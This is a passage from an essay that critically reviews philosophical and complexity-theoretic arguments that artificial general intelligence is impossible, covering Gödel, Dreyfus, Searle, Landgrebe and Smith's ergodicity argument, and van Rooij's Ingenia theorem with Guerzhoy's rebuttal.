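If Lucas is right, a consistent machine can never produce its own Gödel sentence as true. He describes the question that defeats the machine as "rather niggling, even trivial". He expects machines to outdo human minds in many respects, and his argument allows them to do so in nearly all. He also accepts that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have "a mind of its own" and answer Gödel's questions correctly, but he would then no longer call it a machine. An AI system with only this weakness would still count as AGI, and could be a superintelligence.

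The weakness that Gödel's theorem implies for machines would hardly matter in science either. Feferman reports that most everyday mathematics, and apparently all the mathematics that science uses, fits into relatively weak formal systems. A program that listed every proof in such a system would eventually prove every theorem in that mathematics. The listing would take far too long to be practical, so a machine's usefulness would depend on how well it can find worthwhile proofs, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

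Penrose holds that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. This suggests that computers should struggle with proofs that need real insight. AI systems have helped solve long-open mathematical problems, which is evidence against his view unless those problems needed less insight than mathematicians had supposed.

### Skills that nobody can write down

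Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, started from practical skill. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and opposed publication, according to Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. It went on to become the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. His main argument was:

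1. Much human skill is know-how that nobody can state as rules.
2. A computer can acquire a skill only if somebody states it as rules.
3. So there is much human skill that computers can never acquire.

The standard example of such know-how, from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and stays upright by following a series of small curves. For a given tilt, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it would not help. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that expertise in general works this way. In their account, beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't, and experts who try to explain what they are doing tend to fall back on a less skilled way of doing it.

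One could object that Polanyi did find a rule for cycling, so a rule can exist even if cyclists cannot state it. Still, the Dreyfus brothers identified a real problem with the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers asked specialists for their rules, but the specialists could not supply the most important part of what they knew.

Machine learning removed the need for experts to explain how they make judgments. In the board game Go, strong players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape". DeepMind's programmers did not have to define good shape for their system AlphaGo. They trained it on 150,000 games between competent players and then had it play against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, concedes that AlphaGo showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge, which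 people have but can't put into words.

Dreyfus was right that nobody can write down all the rules of a skill, but his conclusion does not follow, because a computer can learn a skill without anyone writing the rules down. What AlphaGo learned about Go is spread over a huge number of connections, and even its makers can't translate it into advice for players.

### Computers that are "not in the world"

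Fjelland tries to rescue the conclusion. Go is a small, idealised world, he argues, whereas people live in a changing one where they have to find out what causes what. His argument has four steps:

1. Human-like intelligence requires knowledge of causes.
2. Correlations alone do not provide that knowledge. Somebody has to intervene, by changing one thing and seeing what happens to another.
3. Computers cannot intervene, because they have no bodies, do not grow up in a culture and do not act in the world.
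4. So computers will never have human-like intelligence.

He gives a good example of the danger of relying on correlations. Google researchers built a system that tracked influenza through what people searched for on Google. In 2013 it reported twice as many visits to doctors for flu-like illness as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It had probably learned to rely on searches linked to winter as well as those linked to flu.

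The first step looks safe, at least for many jobs, because nobody could do much in the world without some knowledge of causes. The claim that learning about causes requires intervening is less secure, and another of Fjelland's own examples counts against it. Researchers who suspected that smoking caused lung cancer could not assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they compared smokers with non-smokers who were alike in other ways, and they reached the right answer. Most people know that smoking causes cancer only because somebody told them, and a language model can learn it from books.

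Computers can also intervene. AlphaGo did so within the game of Go whenever it tried a move against itself and learned from the result. A program that changes a line of code, runs the software again and checks whether the fault has gone is doing an experiment. With a robot arm or laboratory instruments, it could experiment on physical things. Present systems may be clumsy at this, but Fjelland has to show that computers can't do it even in principle.

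He also tested a chatbot called Mitsuku, which had won an annual prize for the most human-like program five times by 2019. When he asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, it gave a reasonable answer. It also called the question dumb but could not explain why, which he writes any child could have done. Mitsuku worked from rules written by people, so its failure fits what Dreyfus said about rule-based programs but is poor evidence about systems that learn.

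Fjelland relies on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's work on causation, but they think computers handle causes badly because computers have no model of reality, which is a problem engineers might solve. Fjelland replies that nobody can have a model of reality, since every model simplifies. But that seems to apply just as much to people's mental models, and people can still reason about causes.

Fjelland predicts that computers will be unable to answer questions about causes or to pass Turing's test by talking like a person. If a machine did either, one of his premises would be false.

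Some later writers who emphasise the body make weaker claims. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence. One is that symbols must connect to things in the world as well as to other symbols, which people achieve through bodily experience. Bakshi concludes that scaling alone cannot produce AGI, but accepts that designs already under development may overcome some of the constraints. On this view, AGI is beyond current methods but may still be possible. Bakshi also warns that humans are our only example of general intelligence, so we have to separate what any such intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. Dreyfus and Fjelland don't do enough of this. The fact that people learn about hammers by using their hands doesn't show that a system needs hands to work out which hammer to buy.

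### New uses for old things

A more recent argument is meant to cover every algorithm, including those that learn. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, describe somebody with a leaking ceiling who wraps a cork in a waxed rag, stuffs it into the hole and holds it there with duct tape. Nobody made any of these things for mending ceilings. Roli and colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals, and they think that general intelligence depends on finding new ones:

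1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can find only what follows from the categories it started with.
4. So algorithms cannot improvise in this way, and no system that runs on algorithms can fully achieve AGI.

The need for improvisation is hard to dispute, and so is the claim that an object's uses cannot all be listed. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners, and someone who knew only that it could hold down papers could not deduce that it could crack a coconut. But it doesn't follow that an algorithm could not find that use. Roli and colleagues themselves explain how a program could do so. It would need to know that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner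 breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. These are ordinary facts about objects, and they will appear many times in the training data of a system trained on a large share of everything people have written. A program with enough general knowledge could therefore work out a new use without a list of uses.

Roli and colleagues would say that such knowledge still confines the program to fixed categories. They compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast but definite number of ways. With sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what pieces there will be. But how much a program is confined depends on how fine its starting categories are. A digital photograph is a grid of dots in a fixed range of colours, and it can show a brick cut into a shape that nobody has made before. Every English novel uses the same few dozen letters and punctuation marks.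 A learning system that starts from elements as small as these can build categories that its designers never thought of. Roli and colleagues are right that a program which calculates only how well engine blocks hold down paper will never discover that they can crack coconuts, but few people would build an AI system like that.

Roli and colleagues' deeper reason for their view is that algorithms cannot want anything. A living thing continually makes and repairs itself, so some things are good for it and others bad. They argue that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no way to tell what is relevant. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) adds that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Roli and colleagues also argue that the inputs of an AI "agent" completely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal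 organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objected that language models have plenty of such history in the gigabytes of connection strengths left by their training. That is a fair answer if history means memory, but the connection strengths do not give the model a body that it has to keep alive, which is what Roli and colleagues chiefly have in mind.

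Of the arguments from skill and body, the claim that machines have no goals of their own is probably the one that learning from data weakens least. But even if no computer ever wants anything, a computer can work towards goals that people give it. A householder with a leaking ceiling can ask one how to use the contents of a kitchen drawer, and a cork in the drawer is relevant because the householder wants the leak to stop.

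Roli and colleagues argue that robots, like computers without bodies, cannot improvise with unfamiliar uses of things. Fjelland's objections, by contrast, would lose much of their force if a machine had a body and an upbringing. Roli and colleagues also grant that AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible. Their definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a machine could fail to meet it and still do most of the work that people do.

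### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument against machine minds is probably the most famous one. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

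| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. By following rules about shapes, the person gives answers as good as a native speaker's | The rulebook would be so vast, and the work so slow, that our intuitions about the person are a poor guide |
| 2. The person does not understand Chinese | The person is only one part; the whole system of person, rulebook and notes may understand it |
| 3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks | With cameras and limbs, a computer could connect its symbols to the things they stand for |
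| 4. So running a program is not enough for understanding | This follows only if the first three steps hold |

Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand a word of Chinese. He thought a camera would not help either, since it would only supply more symbols to manipulate. Philosophers still dispute these replies.

Forecasters don't have to wait for philosophers to settle the debate over Searle's Chinese room, because Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly. His argument therefore doesn't identify any task that a machine can never do, or limit the jobs that AI could take over or the damage that it could cause. Whether machines understand or feel anything may still matter a great deal for how people should treat them.

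Chalmers separates three easily confused questions: what it takes to simulate our physical behaviour, to produce conscious awareness, and to explain that awareness. Searle's argument leads roughly to the view that computation is enough for the behaviour but not for the awareness.

Writers on AI still draw conclusions about what a system can do from claims about whether it understands. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* draws on the Chinese room, among other sources, to describe neural networks as "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding", and concludes that AGI cannot emerge from present kinds of network at any scale. If AGI means matching what people can do, this conclusion also requires that a system without understanding will eventually fail at some task people can manage. That may be true of some systems, such as one that has memorised the answers to an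 exam and would do badly if the questions changed. But the evidence would have to come from failures of that sort, and the Chinese room provides none, because Searle assumes that its answers are as good as a native speaker's.

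## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a human, or even of a crow. They deny that machines might do almost any job people do, which Lucas and Searle both allow. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. In an October 2026 essay, they defend the argument against two replies: that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system, and that AI already does well on tests of general ability.

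### From complex systems to impossibility

In outline, they argue:

1. A complex system, the human brain and nervous system, produces human intelligence.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer runs only mathematical models, and the only way to give it general intelligence is to run a model of the system that produces ours.
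4. So no computer can have general intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith call a system a "logic system" if equations can capture its behaviour, as they can for a clock. The weather, the stock market and all living things are complex systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to such systems in a reply to their book, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024):

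- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- They have different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages are a poor guide to what any one of them will do.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling down.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
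- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its errors make no difference to its purpose, so the model doesn't have to be flawless. The purpose here is to build AGI, and they count an AI as AGI if it copes with the problems of our world about as adequately as we do.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say they mostly use "impossible" in a mathematical sense, for problems that have no solution, regardless of the data, hardware or brains people bring to them. Their example is the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

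They also conclude that machines will never take over the world, because a takeover would require AGI. Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but rejects this further step. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), he questions how much intelligence ruling the world requires, citing the politicians of the last decade. He worries more that people rely on machines that are not intelligent at all. In 1995 the antenna of a cruise ship's satellite navigation system slipped out of position an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The crew trusted the system for thirty more hours, and the ship ran onto a sandbank.

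### Ergodicity

The 2026 essay relies mainly on non-ergodicity. A quantity is ergodic if its long-run average in a single case equals its average over all possible cases. For example, one fair die thrown a million times and a million fair dice thrown once will both average about 3.5.

Wealth often behaves differently. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Landgrebe and Smith consider what happens when players repeat it. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over players grows by 5% a round:

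(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But someone who plays for a long time gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so the growth factor for a single round is

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, there are four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. The gap widens as they continue:

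| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of the typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

By round 100, about 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

Peters uses the example to criticise economists who judge a gamble by its average over people instead of by what happens to one person over time. His remedy is to find a related quantity that is ergodic, in this case the growth rate, and he doesn't conclude that such processes can't be described mathematically. The logarithm of a player's wealth rises by 0.405 on heads and falls by 0.511 on tails, so it changes by an average of about −0.053 a round, whether one follows a single player for a long time or many players at once. The gamble is non-ergodic in wealth, but a very short mathematical model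 describes it completely.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". That may be so, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. Their other example, water in a bottle, has the same problem. They write that the water is ergodic at rest and becomes non-ergodic when somebody heats or shakes it, but engineers understand hot water well enough to build kettles and power stations.

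### The step to machine learning

The essay connects ergodicity to AI through the theory of learning from examples. Training adjusts a system to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

training error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example *n*) / *n*

Developers care about a system's error on future cases. The training error estimates this well only if those cases come from the same source as the training examples, with the same mix of easy and hard ones.

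Landgrebe and Smith are right that low error in training does not guarantee low error under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets differ from the data it learned from. Suppose a camera system misreads 1% of road signs in clear weather, the only weather in its training data, and 40% in snow. If a tenth of its later driving is in snow, it will misread 4.9% of signs. If half is, it will misread 20.5%. No one could have predicted either figure from the 1% training error alone.

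They then claim that because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, this difference will always exist. But non-ergodicity doesn't imply distribution shift. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Everybody takes one coin and tosses it for life. Each person's average is 90% or 10% heads, while the average over people is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic even though nothing about it ever changes. New players would have the same mixture of coins as past players, so a program trained on past players' tosses could usually tell which coin a new player had after a few tosses.

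Distribution shift can also occur when a process is ergodic. If the same seasons repeated forever, the average temperature over many years would equal the average over the days of the calendar. But a program trained only on data from July would still do badly in January. Training it on data from the whole year would fix this.

Landgrebe and Smith need a different claim, that the world keeps producing situations unlike the past in ways that matter, which it often does. Saba's (2022) review of their book, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Once there are many of them, their behaviour changes the traffic, so data from before they arrived no longer describes it accurately.

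This is a real difficulty, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. Driving lessons do not guarantee that a learner can handle unfamiliar roads, either. A system might learn something that still holds when conditions change, such as the fact that ice is slippery, or it might continue learning after its release. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI systems handle unfamiliar situations, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves predict that machines will fail tests with constantly renewed material. They accept that the flaws they find in current benchmarks weaken the evidence for AGI but do not prove it impossible.

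### How people cope

If no system that learns from the past can cope with a changing, non-ergodic world, people ought to fail too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. That describes the difference they see between people and machines but doesn't explain it. People also get a good deal of preparation from childhood and evolution.

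Simon thinks the word "cope" is ambiguous. It could mean doing as well as somebody who had adequate models of the weather, the economy and other people. Nobody copes in that sense. We can't say whether it will rain on our street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so we pack for both sun and rain. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men. "Cope" could also mean getting by with rules of thumb that usually work, which people certainly do. But then there is no obvious reason why a computer would need an adequate model of the world to do the same.

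Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point about driving. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. Rapaport would compare self-driving cars and human drivers by their total number of serious accidents, and he accepts that the cars might have some kinds of accident that people don't. This seems the right comparison, and it fits Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI, which requires only roughly human-level adequacy.

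Rapaport also argues that any useful model has to leave things out, because a creature that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, including language models, which they count as models of mostly correct syntax. The dispute is therefore about how incomplete a machine's model of the world can be before the machine copes worse than humans do, and the non-ergodicity of complex systems doesn't settle that.

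### The brain as a physical system

The best-known reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. The Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Landgrebe and Smith set out the reply like this:

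1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from one moment to the next.
3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer could simulate those changes as precisely as anyone liked.
4. So nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what a brain does.

One of their three answers is that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature. This is fair, so the reply doesn't prove that AGI is possible. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that AGI is impossible either. To show that, a sceptic would need a reason to think that the principle fails for brains.

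Another answer is that the principle assumes someone already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Even one byte per particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, and a quantum state takes far more than that. Nobody could measure the state anyway. This looks like a decisive objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom. Much simpler systems have also been hard to model. Scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that they still could not model its behaviour.

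But a useful simulation might not need to follow every particle. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who would find a description of every atom in the balloon useless and distracting. Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith think the whole system has to work, because drugs and disease can impair thinking by disturbing only part of the system. Damage to one part of a petrol engine can also stop a car, but an electric car doesn't need a copy of that engine.

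Their last answer is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and would not predict an open environment. This is the weakest of the three answers, because the brain being simulated couldn't predict its environment either. If the simulation received the same sights and sounds as the original, it would meet their definition of AGI, because it would respond as that person would.

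Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, who hold that mental events are physical events in the brain. Billions of physical objects, human brains, therefore already have general intelligence, and no law of nature forbids a physical object from having it. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, and well-established laws rule one out. A sceptic who accepts that brains are physical has to explain why computers in particular could never do what brains do.

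### What a neural network can represent

A second theoretical reply starts from the universal approximation theorems of the late 1980s. A function is a rule that gives an output for every input. The theorems show that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network could approximate it.

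Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training would ever find it. The theorems also cover a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas the world is open and changing. And the theorems assume that there is a stable function to approximate, which Landgrebe and Smith doubt.

The point about training is correct and important. The doubt about stability is less convincing. People do answer the same question differently on different days, but a network that computes a fixed function can do so too if its input includes the earlier conversation. Landgrebe and Smith concede that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". This rules out one way in which AGI could have been impossible, which is that neural networks could not represent the required behaviour.

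### Present and future mathematics

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith promise a mathematical impossibility, but their evidence supports only the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems. He argues that their conclusion requires the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. In much of the book, they examine existing methods and find them inadequate, using phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport finds no proof in the book like the one for the halting problem, which assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction.

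Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics could make it possible to model complex systems. They argue that it would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

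Saba, a more sympathetic critic, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. He finds it very convincing that known mathematics can't describe the mind. But he writes that "never" is a very long time, and that the mathematics that mental processes require may just not have been discovered yet.

These objections seem right about what Landgrebe and Smith have shown. But they don't show that the new mathematics will arrive, and a forecaster could reasonably doubt that it will this century. The 2026 essay, as noted earlier, also rests more on practice than on proof. Still, if AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has ruled out, that is a reason to expect AGI later, or to be less confident that it will come at all, but it doesn't justify setting the probability at zero.

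### Building without a model

The most doubtful premise is that a machine has to model the brain to match it. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder, and no ladder is long enough. He sees the goal of AI as producing results like ours, which a machine might do by a different method. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs, from emulating it, which means producing them by the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that emulation is impossible.

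Simon adds a distinction between copying one thing and making another of the same type. A computer can generate a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. Similarly, it may never be possible for a program to predict what a particular person will decide when a choice is finely balanced, but AGI can be intelligent without replicating any particular person. Simon compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music.

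Landgrebe and Smith say they have considered and rejected other routes to AGI. Their general reason is that every AI program is a set of mathematical models, so the limits of modelling are also the limits of AI. This argument uses "model" in two senses. Any program is a mathematical object, and people in the field call a trained network a "model", but it doesn't follow that the network is a model *of* a brain. For example, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go without containing a model of him.

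Builders also do not need to be able to predict what their systems will do. Simon's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules are easy to program, but one generally has to run a pattern to find out what it will do. Saba makes the same point with programs that rewrite themselves as they run, and he recalls John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, remarking that we can build systems we cannot understand. Astral Codex Ten's review suggests that if intelligent systems are too complex to model, it may be impossible to guarantee their safety, rather than to build them.

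Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the idea that making an intelligent system requires a model of one. Animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and over hundreds of millions of years this produced brains that can do mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith deny that engineers could set up a comparable process in a machine, because nobody can model evolution either. But farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity, because they only had to recognise the plants and animals they wanted more of. Similarly, the designers of a neural network choose a measure of success and a procedure for improving on it, without needing to know in advance what the finished network will look like inside.

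The comparison with evolution has limits. Brains are not digital computers, and they might depend on some process that a digital computer can't reproduce, although Landgrebe and Smith don't identify one. Evolution shows that a blind search can find general intelligence, but it involved an enormous number of animals over a very long time, and people might not have the resources for a search of their own.

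## The argument that learning human behaviour is computationally intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that such a search is impossible in practice, and they offer a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do. The examples are free of errors and bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method that exists or ever will. According to their "Ingenia theorem", the task would still take an astronomical amount of time and data.

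They still accept that some program could behave as people do, and deny only that Ingenia could find it by learning. To illustrate that something possible in principle may not be achievable in practice, they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

### Hard problems and reductions

Suppose the host of a party has a list of which guests know each other, and wants to find out whether half the guests all know one another. With 30 guests, there are about 155 million possible groups of 15, and a fast computer could check them in less than a second. With 100 guests, there are about 10²⁹ possible groups of 50, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3 trillion years. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that stays fast for every possible list as the party grows.

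Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. A problem is intractable if the number of steps grows faster than that for every method, for example as 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The party problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as the host could check a proposed group by looking up each pair. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a tractable method for solving it would give a tractable method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture called P ≠ NP. A June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, still treated it as unproved.

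Researchers usually show that a new problem is hard by *reducing* a known hard problem to it. Suppose the host now wants half the guests to form a group in which nobody knows anybody else. A method for finding such a group would also solve the first problem, because the host could swap "know" and "don't know" throughout the list and then run the method. If the second problem were tractable, the first would be too. The first is NP-hard, so the second is too.

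### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task *AI-by-Learning*. They describe each situation as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behaviour as another string. In any situation some behaviours are acceptable, meaning that a person might do them. Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and has to find a program no longer than a limit *K*, which represents the memory available. The program passes if, in a newly drawn situation,

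probability of an acceptable behaviour ≥ (number of acceptable behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random choice. If two of eight possible behaviours are acceptable, choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The margin ε can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power such as 1/*n*². Ingenia's method may even fail on most attempts, if its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such weak requirements to strengthen their conclusion. If meeting them is intractable, making a faithful imitation of a person must be at least as hard.

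The old problem that they reduce to this one is *Perfect-vs-Chance*. It involves strings of *n* zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a length limit *k*. Whoever has to solve it knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length *k* or less gets every label right.
2. No program of length *k* or less, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The task is to decide which. "Noticeably" has an exact meaning here: in the second case, the probability of a correct label is at most

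1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*))

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 1/2, the excess over one half is about 10⁻³⁰.

A perfect program and a useless one are so different that it sounds easy to tell the two cases apart. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for three decades. Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that somebody has a tractable method, M, for AI-by-Learning. That person could use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

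1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run M on examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, it would pass Ingenia's test, so M must be able to find a program that beats chance, and with enough attempts it almost certainly will. If no program of the permitted length noticeably beats chance, M cannot find one that does. M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if P ≠ NP and random choices don't help, so under those assumptions no such M exists.

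Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that because engineers build AI systems in months or years, their methods cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, and the systems must fail even its low standard. However much AI improves, they write, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply the same argument to language, reasoning and perception separately, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not build these abilities one by one and join them together, since that would be a tractable way of building the whole, which they argue cannot exist.

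They also use the theorem against people who call AGI inevitable. They argue that knowing a search is bound to succeed requires a feasible procedure that is certain to find its target, and nobody has one. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims certainty, but a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving doesn't need a guaranteed procedure, just as a doctor can expect a patient to recover without one.

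### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

Nothing in the proof is specific to human beings, which is the basis of the main objection to it. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they explain the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, which fixes how often each situation comes up and what people do in it. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently generate examples. Their appendix requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

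The reduction works only with the second meaning. It gives M the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that was excellent at learning human behaviour might fail on them, and we couldn't tell from its failure whether a perfect program existed. Similarly, if a host's guests are all married couples who know only their own spouses, the host can easily find a group of strangers that makes up half the guests by choosing one person from each couple. This method wouldn't work for an arbitrary list of guests, so it wouldn't make the general problem tractable.

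If M has to work for every distribution, the proof works, but "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem. The theorem then shows that no tractable method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. The name would fit if M had to work only for human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved the theorem for that case.

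Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who answer a question mostly use real words in a grammatical order. A learner can use this structure, but the proof assumes none of it.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make learning intractable for tasks that computers can do. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so it would follow that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network did it in 2012. In case that was extraordinary luck, Guerzhoy adds a simpler task: sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would make this intractable to learn too, although a program only has to compute an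 average and compare it with 128.

Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. For example, the proof still covers distributions of gibberish, which a computer can produce efficiently but people rarely speak.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard to meet. Those conditions do make their version of the task easier. But their version also requires a method to work for every distribution, which could make it much harder than the real task, and they have not shown that it is easier overall. Guerzhoy's objection therefore seems decisive against their claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is intractable.

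### Hard in the worst case

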